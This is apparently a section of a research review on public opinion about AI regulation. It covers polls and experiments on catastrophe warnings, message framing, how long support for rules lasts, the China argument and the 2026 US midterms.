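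Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, reports a poll of another 2,000 adults. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove advanced AI safe. At least a third must have supported both, even though development cannot continue during a pause. People seem to have used the questions to express a general wish for caution, so neither figure is good evidence of a settled policy choice.

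Campaign groups sometimes report lower support than independent pollsters. The AI Policy Institute found 71 per cent support for mandatory safety testing before release, well below the 86 per cent support for independent standards in the Quinnipiac University Poll. The Future of Life Institute's poll found roughly two-thirds support for a pause, not far above the 59 per cent that Conjointly found in December 2025. These comparisons are rough because the samples and questions differ, but the alternatives offered to respondents appear to affect the results more than who sponsored the poll.

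### When a question names a cost

Pollsters sometimes mention a drawback when they ask about a rule, because support for a rule with no stated drawback reveals little about what people would give up for it. The 86 per cent who backed independent standards "even if it slows down AI development" seem to have accepted such a drawback. But in the AP-NORC survey of the same month, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, and for those people slower development would be an extra benefit of the standards.

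Other polls have mentioned drawbacks of slow AI development that more people might mind. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77 per cent wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23 per cent preferred faster breakthroughs, even with mistakes. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to manage risks, and two in ten wanted to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China.

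These majorities are larger than the one in the conjoint experiment, where respondents preferred safety to innovation in roughly 60 per cent of direct comparisons. Wording probably explains some of the difference. Few people would choose mistakes over getting something right, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg described safety and innovation in neutral terms of similar length. The samples and formats also differed, but nationality is unlikely to explain the gap, since the preference for safety was stronger in the United States than in most of the other countries.

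Most voters may also not see falling behind China as a serious drawback. Ortutay and Sanders report that slightly fewer than half of Americans considered competition with China a highly important aim for AI policy. A stricter test would name drawbacks that respondents would face themselves and vary their size at random. Pollsters could ask one group whether it would accept safety testing that delayed a new medical tool by a month, and ask another group about a delay of two years. If support were almost as high for the longer delay, that would be good evidence that people want the testing enough to accept a long wait.

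### Why party differences depend on the question

Agreement between Democrats and Republicans also varies with the question. In the Annenberg survey of summer 2026, Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to say the government had done too little to regulate AI. Labow reports that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. But similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritise human control of AI.

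Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a much smaller gap between the parties than the Annenberg survey does. In August 2026, 62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans wanted strict regulation. This suggests that general attitudes to regulation don't explain the large Annenberg gap, because they should have divided the parties just as much on a question about strict regulation.

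A more likely explanation is that the Annenberg question asked people to judge the current government, which a Republican president leads. The question about pace may have had a similar effect, because President Trump has opposed slowing AI development. When pollsters ask about a rule without connecting it to the president's record, Republicans support it almost as much as Democrats do.

Republicans are now more confident in AI than Democrats, but most people in both parties still want strict regulation. In the Rutgers survey, 56 per cent of Republicans and 44 per cent of Democrats were confident that AI would act in the public interest, almost exactly the reverse of the figures from late 2024.

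## What catastrophe warnings do to opinion in experiments

Experiments that give a warning of catastrophe to randomly chosen people can show what the warning adds to support for AI oversight. Polls can't show this, because the people who have read most about AI's dangers may have been worried already.

These warnings use a *catastrophe framing*, which presents AI mainly as a possible cause of mass death, extinction or loss of human control. In response, a reader might believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, worry about it, support a rule to prevent it, or take action, such as signing a petition. None of these responses guarantees the next. Someone can believe that an asteroid might destroy civilisation without worrying about it, and most people who favour a rule never write to a politician about it. The experiments so far provide the most evidence about belief and the least about action.

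### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in total, for their paper *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms, meaning those already occurring or expected soon, such as job loss, fraud, misinformation and bias. A third group read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi started with real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

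Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed average ratings, compared with seeing no headlines.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
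| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | under 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
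| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | under 0.005 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect, but when there is no effect, about one in 20 tests will still fall below that threshold by chance. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they could expect three or four false positives even if the headlines changed nothing.

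Adjusted p-values correct for this by making each test harder to pass when there are many. The simplest method multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, so with the third experiment's 24 hypotheses, a p-value of 0.04 would become 0.96. Hoes and Gilardi's milder adjustment turned 0.04 into 0.25, still well above the threshold.

The catastrophe headlines passed this stricter test in both experiments that used the five-point scale. The change was small, about what would happen if one participant in four moved up by one point, or 6 or 7 per cent of the scale's range. On the ten-point scale, it was about 3 per cent of the range. All three estimates are in the same direction, so the headlines probably had an effect, but its size is uncertain.

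It is also unclear what participants came to believe, because the best evidence that warnings change beliefs comes from the capability question, which was the vaguest. It asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and a person can think AI capable of causing a catastrophe while considering one very unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi noticed after the first experiment that the question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they added separate questions about each.

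Even people who had just read about extinction considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophe. Participants in the third experiment also rated the impact of a catastrophe, if one happened, about the same as that of immediate harms. Like the German public's low risk score for the destruction of humanity, this is a reason not to take people's ratings of extinction too literally.

In their first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants whether they supported a petition for responsible AI development and would sign one. In the second, they asked about support for AI governance. The article does not report how the headlines affected these answers, so its published results cover beliefs about AI but not what people wanted done about it.

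### The distraction hypothesis

Hoes and Gilardi designed the experiments to test the *distraction hypothesis*, the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI is already causing. Some critics add that this suits technology companies, because a debate about speculative future systems puts less pressure on them over the products they sell now.

If the hypothesis held for public opinion, people who read the catastrophe headlines should have rated immediate harms lower. Six of the seven estimates in the table were increases, although most were too small to distinguish from zero. The seventh, from the second experiment, was a fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. The third experiment, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random,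 found no such fall.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses this result to argue that concerns about AI generally do not compete. Its title makes the stronger claim that one worry tends to strengthen another. The first experiment supports this, since the catastrophe headlines also made AI seem more capable of immediate harms. However, the effect was weaker in the third experiment and did not hold after adjustment. The correlations between worries in Travis M.'s survey don't show that raising one concern raises the rest, since they may only reflect a general unease about AI.

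A survey also lets participants rate every risk highly, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time for debate. Extinction could displace algorithmic bias in the news and in parliament even if no individual became less concerned about bias. Hoes suitably limits the conclusion in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. A stricter test would ask people to divide a fixed budget between the two kinds of risk.

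### Longer and more vivid warnings

A fuller account of the danger might change more minds than a headline. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other large-scale harms from AI. This was a side test in an experiment on whether describing AI in human terms affects opinion. The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI, and the wording made little difference to their views.

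People who read the warnings came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and became less confident that testing can make AI safe. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors of about 147,000 for the question about society and about 37 for the questions about testing, meaning the data were that many times more likely if opinions had changed than if they had not. The result for losing control of AI was inconclusive, although this is a central theme of most catastrophe warnings. Opinions about AI replacing human workers hardly changed.

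The result for safety testing is less secure than it looks from its Bayes factor. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, so the second set may have produced gloomier answers regardless of the reading. The question about society was identical both times, which makes that change easier to trust, though some people may have guessed the study's purpose and adjusted their second answer to fit. The readers of the neutral texts answered the same questions and would have made a good comparison group, but Hou and colleagues compared the warned readers' answers only with their own earlier ones.

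The way a danger is described seems to affect how much people worry. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a study of 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia who each read one story about AI risk. Concern rose after every story, but significantly more after stories with identifiable victims than after stories with statistics. Readers found the stories about individuals more vivid, and in a statistical analysis this accounted for the difference. Writers who warn of extinction have a harder task because they are describing the deaths of billions of unnamed people, but they could still tell the story of one family in a disaster.

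AI experts' opinions may be harder to change. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts and randomly assigned each to one of four readings. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI misuse that did not mention extinction. Experts became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people continued past the readings, about 22 per reading, so Field could have detected only a large effect. Some of the resistance was to the style of the warnings, and one expert complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

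### An audience at Harvard

The most dramatic figures come from a public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety, and the audience asked questions at the end.

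*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on an event attended by about 180 people, 89 of whom completed a survey both before and after. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

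The rise in the median overstates the change. Respondents chose from seven bands, such as 40–60 per cent and 60–80 per cent, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its band, so the median can jump 20 points when only a few people near the median change their answer. The average rose by about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Fifty-four of the 89 people kept their original answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

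People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but a change in two people is very weak evidence. Respondents also reported their prior knowledge only after the event. Someone whose mind the talk had changed might have decided that they hadn't known much before, which would create part of this pattern.

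Support for making the risk of extinction a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 per cent. This question is closer to policy than one about probability, but it doesn't mention a specific rule, so a person could agree with it and still oppose a pause, a licensing system or any other measure.

The event had no control group, and the speaker co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some attendees may have felt pressure to report more concern after the talk, although the survey was anonymous. An early study of American and Dutch readers, described in the online post *Paper Summary*, has a similar weakness because it gave everyone the same warning. The Harvard audience was also very unusual, with a median estimate of 50 per cent before the talk, compared with a median of 5 per cent among AI researchers who answered a similar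 question in 2023.

### How far support for rules moves

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), an earlier study, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues tested whether a single sentence could change opinions. They told some Americans that AI could "spell the end of humanity" and others that it could improve lives. Support for developing AI was 55 per cent among those who read the warning, 59 per cent among those who read the positive sentence and 58 per cent among those who read neither.

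A mock newspaper article had larger effects in a May 2024 experiment with about 3,000 Americans. One group read an article on AI's risks and another read one on its benefits, each about 400 words long, while a control group read only a definition of AI. The article about risks lowered people's expectations of how AI would affect jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale. It raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by only 0.21 points. Agreement that scientists should understand all of AI's potential problems before releasing more of it rose by 0.31 points.

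So expectations moved almost four times as far as support for regulation, probably in part because most people already want AI regulated, which leaves less room for a warning to raise support. The article about benefits improved expectations by 0.40 points but did not noticeably reduce support for regulation. That fits the weak link between expected benefit and support for regulation in O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' survey.

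This experiment is better evidence about concrete harms than about catastrophe. Its negative article covered serious errors, surveillance and students who never learn to write, along with harm from unfeeling robots. The comparison with the control group is also imperfect. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on either article, but the control group had no article to read, so the remaining readers may have been more patient or more interested in AI than the control group.

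In a separate experiment, negative messages about AI's environmental impact also increased support for regulating AI, while positive messages reduced that support. Warnings about concrete harms can therefore raise support for rules, though a rule about energy use may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

### Fear and belief in a remedy

A warning might frighten people without making them want a rule. Researchers who study health campaigns have a theory about when this happens, and the communication scholar Kim Witte published an influential version in 1992. In this theory, people who receive a warning first judge the threat. If it seems minor or unlikely to affect them, they ignore it. If it seems serious, they consider whether the remedy works and whether they can carry it out. People who believe in the remedy try to reduce the danger, while those who don't try to reduce their fear instead,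 perhaps by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

This theory fits warnings about smoking easily, because the person at risk can quit. Nobody can regulate AI alone, so a person deciding whether to sign a petition has to believe both that regulation would work and that another signature would help. Supporting a rule in a survey takes no effort, so only the first belief matters there. The theory therefore allows for a warning that raises support in surveys but leads to no action.

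A warning about catastrophe could make a rule less appealing. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and that safety testing would halve it, removing 5 percentage points of risk. After reading a frightening article, the reader thinks the chance is 20 per cent, but also that AI systems are so hard to understand that testing would cut it by only a fifth, or 4 points. Testing now seems slightly less useful, although the danger seems twice as great. If the loss of confidence in testing that Hou and colleagues found is real, their articles may have had a similar effect. Such a reader might support a ban instead, because a ban doesn't depend on testing.

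An experiment with 1,200 Americans, run for a master's dissertation, comes closest to testing the theory on AI. A control group read nothing, and the other three groups each read a different article. All three articles explained that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by escaping human control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

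The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Among readers of the fear article, 9 per cent rated the risk of an AI catastrophe as extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. Readers found the fear article less credible than the others, which reduced its effect.

The order was different for regulation. All three articles increased support for a federal AI agency similar to the one that approves new drugs in the United States, and the hope article increased it most. People who felt more fear were more supportive, but so were those who thought regulation would work, and the hope article was better at persuading readers of that.

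This is roughly what the theory predicts, because the hope article described both a threat and a remedy. But the evidence is weak, because the differences in support between the three articles were not statistically significant. The theory also predicts that the mixed article would do particularly well, since it combined a frightening threat with a possible remedy, but it had no clear advantage. Each emotion was represented by only one article, so other differences between the texts could have affected the results.

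The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Fear increased support and hope reduced it. That makes sense if people see a pause as an emergency measure, which seems less necessary after reading that efforts to reduce the risk are going well. Campaigns for a regulator and for a pause may therefore need different messages.

Both the fear and hope articles also slightly increased participants' intentions to read more about AI's risks or start a conversation about them in the next six months. As the researcher admitted, the study tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses. The smaller results could therefore be false positives of the kind that Hoes and Gilardi's adjustment was meant to remove.

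Professional advice on communication also favours offering a remedy. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends moving away from stories of inevitable harm and explaining how people can design AI to serve the public. A reader who believes the harm is inevitable has little reason to support any rule.

### Which messages people say would make them act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked more directly about action. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. In each, they saw four messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

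Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, which performed the most consistently. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest success, particularly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. AI that helps someone build such a weapon is also a catastrophic risk, so the poor result for existential risk is evidence against using warnings of extinction more than against using warnings of catastrophe in general.

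The method forces people to choose, which prevents them from calling every message persuasive. But it measures only how messages compare with each other. Suppose 5 per cent of people would sign a petition with no message, 20 per cent after reading about extinction and 25 per cent after reading about jobs. The extinction message would lose the comparison with the jobs message even though it had quadrupled the number of signatures. It would also lose if it had put people off signing. Trippenbach and colleagues had no group without a message, so their results can't show whether a losing message raised or lowered support.

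People are also poor judges of what would make them act, and the study did not record whether anyone signed anything. Its focus groups give reason to doubt the winning theme, because participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own employment with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

A separate study of petitions on Change.org adds to that doubt. Researchers in several countries tested competing political narratives about the economic effects of AI and automation. The narratives shifted people's policy preferences in the expected directions, but they also made people less likely to mobilise politically and reduced support for the more extreme petitions. Changing people's opinions about AI policy and getting them to act appear to be separate problems, even when the message is about economic effects, which are supposed to be the easiest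 to mobilise people around.

### Warning of catastrophe or stressing concrete harms

Many people who argue about these messages agree that AI could be catastrophic but disagree about how to get protection from it. Trippenbach and colleagues want rules that would reduce the risk of extinction but think campaigners should begin with jobs and children. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar argument about the public while supporting continued work on catastrophic risk.

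Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why warnings of extinction fail. Reminders of death make people defensive, few people grasp exponential growth intuitively, and people engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested these explanations on messages about AI. The first explanation fits the other experiments poorly. If people generally dismissed warnings of extinction, the catastrophe headlines should not have made AI seem more dangerous, and the fear article should not have raised perceived risk more than the hope article did.

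*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, also counts against the first explanation. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that it influenced opinion and policy, but reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This explains why nuclear war felt more real to them than an AI takeover feels to people today, but not why a film full of death didn't make them defensive. The lack of personal reference points therefore explains the poor results of extinction messages better than a general refusal to think about death does.

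Supporters of catastrophe warnings can point to the experiments on belief and to the dissertation's finding that fear did most to raise support for a pause. They can also argue that people who worry about chatbots harming children may be satisfied with age limits, and people who worry about jobs with retraining, but neither measure would stop a company from building a system it could not control. If the public never hears about that danger, it has no reason to ask for rules against it.

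Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that rules introduced for one harm can protect against another. Public anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection, all of which would also help against catastrophic risks. They compare this with how separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy. But they concede that politicians might stop at parental controls and content warnings. Message experiments can't settle this, because it depends on what legislators do after the public becomes concerned.

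Legislators may also respond to different messages than the public does. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI with persuading more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly by talking about catastrophic risk. Public backing is a real action, which most of the experiments did not measure, but the campaign had no comparison group. The same team might have persuaded as many politicians by talking about fraud, or the politicians who agreed might already have been concerned.

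The evidence that messages about concrete harms make people act is no stronger than the evidence for catastrophe warnings. The mock news article raised support for regulation, the stories about individual victims raised worry, and people said the messages about jobs would move them most. Researchers recorded all of these answers shortly after the message, when its effect was probably near its strongest. They could compare the two kinds of message directly by randomly assigning people to read about extinction, jobs or nothing, and then offering everyone the same petition for mandatory safety testing. The signature counts would show whether either message makes people act, and whether concern about jobs can produce support for a rule aimed at catastrophe.

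## How long support for regulation lasts

Researchers measured nearly all the effects of AI warnings soon after people read or heard them, but a law can take years to pass. Whether support for AI oversight lasts that long is four separate questions. Does one message have a lasting effect on the person who receives it? Does national opinion hold steady over the years? Does support last when people hear opposing arguments and are told about costs? Do people care enough to vote on the issue?

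Someone may forget an article about AI within a week and still want regulation, because they wanted it before they read the article. Another person may want regulation for twenty years without ever considering it when choosing a candidate.

### How quickly a message wears off

No published experiment on warnings of AI catastrophe appears to include a follow-up survey weeks later. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that raises awareness of extinction risks, showed each of 350 Americans one of seven articles or videos about the danger from AI. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale, depending on the item. The Observatory measured only this short-term effect and called for studies that follow people over time.

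Research on other political issues is the best available guide. *Getting real* (2011), by Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese, reports a framing experiment with 625 people, in which participants read news that emphasised one aspect of an issue or another. The researchers checked for effects again after a day, a week and two weeks, and called them "surprisingly persistent". The effects lasted longest among people with moderate political knowledge and faded much faster among those who knew a lot or very little. Perhaps people who know little forget the message, while those who know a lot soon return to their earlier views.

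Two weeks is still short compared with the time it takes to pass a law. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed people for longer, though on topics other than AI regulation. Participants chatted by text with a human or AI persuader, and the researchers contacted them again in September 2026. About 14 per cent of the AI persuaders' original effect remained, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In one of the studies, professional fundraisers and an AI model asked people to donate to charity. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

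If the effects of AI warnings on policy views faded at a similar rate, they would almost disappear. The mock newspaper article from May 2024 raised the importance readers gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale. If 14 per cent of that effect remained, it would be 0.03 points.

People also hear arguments against regulation. The political scientists Chong and Druckman reported in 2010 that when opposing messages arrive days or weeks apart, most people give more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one has faded. Their later paper *Counter-Framing Effects*, an experiment that followed people over time, found that people motivated to form a strong opinion from the first message tend to defend it against later ones. A warning about AI therefore gives little protection against a later industry campaign unless it made the reader think hard enough to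 reach a firm view.

Arguments against regulation should fade in the same way, with people drifting back towards their usual opinion. Suppose 66 per cent of people want more regulation and a warning raises that to 71 per cent. If 14 per cent of the increase lasts, support settles at 66.7 per cent. This fading is a serious problem for a campaign that has to create support from nothing, but a majority already supported AI regulation before most of these warnings appeared.

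### What repeated questions show

Polls can show whether national opinion is stable only if they repeat the same question, because small changes in wording can move support by 20 points or more. The table lists the main questions that pollsters have repeated.

| What people were asked | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 60%, December 2025 | 66%, October 2026 |
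| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 65%, February–March 2026 | 68%, June–July 2026 |
| Support a government-imposed pause (Conjointly) | 64%, June 2023 | 59%, December 2025 |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 50%, June 2025 | 52%, June 2026 |
| Local officials who agree that government should regulate AI (Hatz and colleagues) | 56%, 2022 | 74%, 2023 |

The first figures come from Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator is a progressive polling project, but its politics are unlikely to explain a change between two of its own surveys. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, a six-point rise would be somewhat larger than sampling error usually produces. Only 12 per cent wanted less regulation in October.

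Among the general public, no figure in the table moved by more than six points, and the figures did not all move in the same direction. The headline of YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* points to growing concern, although worry is not the same as support for rules. Support shows no sign of collapsing so far, but most of these series cover a year or less. A steady average can also hide changes in individual opinion. If ten people in every hundred stopped supporting regulation and ten others started, the poll would show no change.

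The largest rise was among American local officials around the release of ChatGPT. For *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, town and city officials about six months before the release and 504 about six months after. Support for government regulation rose by 18 points. But the officials did not become detectably more pessimistic about what AI would do, and their support for particular policies, such as audits for bias in hiring, did not change significantly.

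This doesn't fit well with the idea that people want regulation because they see more risk. ChatGPT may have made a remote question practical, so that officials who were already worried began to think government should act. The survey design could also explain the result. The two surveys questioned different people, and each official saw only some of the questions about effects and policies, so a modest change in those answers could have gone unnoticed.

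### Opposing arguments

People who have never heard the case against regulation may stop supporting it once they do. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, tested this by giving people arguments for and against a proposal that AI systems must pass a government test if they make important decisions about people's lives, such as who gets a loan or a job. Between 59 and 69 per cent found each opposing argument convincing, including that so much caution would hurt innovation. More people, between 77 and 84 per cent, found the supporting arguments convincing, and majorities of both parties backed the proposal in the end.

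Even on the lowest figures, 59 and 77 per cent, at least 36 per cent of respondents must have found both sides convincing. They saw the arguments together. In a real campaign, they might hear the two sides months apart, from groups with very different budgets, and the result could depend on which side they heard last.

Belief in catastrophic risk from AI seems easier to weaken than support for regulation. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes informal polls in which Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read an argument for the danger, and estimated it again. In the first poll, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Twenty-one people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. If people were equally likely to raise or lower their estimates,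 a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 80 polls.

Without the counterarguments, 20 per cent of people in the main poll raised their estimate and 15 per cent lowered it. The average rose by only about 1.3 percentage points. AI Impacts also included a dummy argument, that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and respondents found it about as compelling as the real ones. Much of the movement may therefore be noise, and the polls included no questions about policy. Still, they suggest that a message about extinction that persuades readers on its own may fail once they see the counterarguments.

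### The argument about China

Opponents of regulation in the United States often argue that strict rules would let China take the lead in AI. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even at the risk of falling behind China. The polling firm Change Research found a similar majority in March 2025, when it asked about regulation making American companies less competitive globally. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it.

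In the 2025 survey, most voters also wanted to keep America ahead and to slow China's AI development. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar order of priorities from a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations with its own interest in restricting AI.

An older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, gives some reason to doubt that support for regulation will last. The group asked people whether they preferred policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and asked again. Support for speed rose by 14 points, but only to 33 per cent. The rise was more than twice that in Navigator's figure for regulation over ten months, although the questions differ and people gave their second answer straight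 after hearing the argument.

The argument may also lead people to favour an international rule over no rule. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August in which a message-testing firm played participants scripts for and against AI regulation. Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement. But in the poll by America's New Majority Project, 74 per cent of Americans did not trust China's ruling party to keep such an agreement.

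The script that promised great advances in health, food production and the economy did worse than the argument about China, and participants disbelieved much of it. But Engagious was looking for a persuasive case for guardrails, so it had less reason to write the strongest case against them. Conservatives accepted specific measures, such as government tests and a "kill switch", more readily than "more regulation" in general. An opponent could therefore lower support by talking about bureaucracy without mentioning AI.

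### Why majority support may not count for much

A politician has little reason to act on an opinion that nobody will vote on, so the political effect of support for regulation depends partly on *salience*, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Suppose a district has 1,000 voters, of whom 660 want more AI regulation and 120 want less. If 10 of the 660 and 30 of the 120 would change their vote over the issue, a candidate who backs regulation gains 10 votes and loses 30, even though most voters agree with the candidate.

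AI quickly became a higher priority for Americans in 2026. Navigator asked Americans to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 11 per cent in August 2026, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in early October. That put AI level with crime and taxes, but still far behind inflation (61 per cent), jobs and the economy (44 per cent) and health care (41 per cent).

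Ten points of the 14-point rise in interest came after August, amid news about rogue AI agents, calls from company leaders for a slowdown, and an election campaign. Interest that grew so quickly could also fall quickly. The share of people who wanted more regulation rose by only six points between December and October, so people's attention to AI changed more than their views on what should be done about it.

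People have also become more likely to name AI as an extinction risk without being prompted. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports five surveys that asked Americans, in an open question, to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. The share who named AI was 7 per cent in December 2022, 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent in April 2024, 24 per cent in December 2025 and 34 per cent in 2026. Each survey had only about 300 participants from an online panel. The group calls its method rough and does not consider the 34 per cent figure very meaningful on its own, but the rise is harder to dismiss because the method stayed the same.

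In 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues argued that warnings of extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation. The newer figures show growing awareness, but people who name a danger in a survey haven't necessarily mobilised against it. Navigator's question doesn't show what people wanted politicians to do about AI, and some who called AI a priority may have been thinking of jobs or electricity bills.

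### The November 2026 midterms

The American congressional elections of November 2026 were the first large test of whether AI as an issue could change how people vote. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres, which house the computers for AI, helped shape key races as Democrats won control of Congress.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, and large majorities opposed having one built in their community. But data centres were not the most important issue. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters said the economy was the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten said the state of democracy, which leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues combined. It is easy for voters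 to call something a major factor when a pollster names it, so the exit-poll figure probably overstates how many votes depended on data centres.

Most opponents of data centres voted Democratic. But most Republicans also opposed having one in their area and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, so to them, at least, the issue mattered less than party. Opposition to a local data centre is also a poor measure of demand for AI oversight, because a person may object to the noise or the electricity bills without having a view on whether anyone should test AI systems for dangerous abilities.

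Industry spending did not produce clear victories. Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that super PACs funded by the AI and cryptocurrency industries spent $250 million. They won the safe races, but most of their money in competitive races backed losing candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) adds that most of the Republicans AI super PACs supported lost. Many of those Republicans might have lost anyway in a good year for Democrats, so the results do not show that voters were punishing them for their backers.

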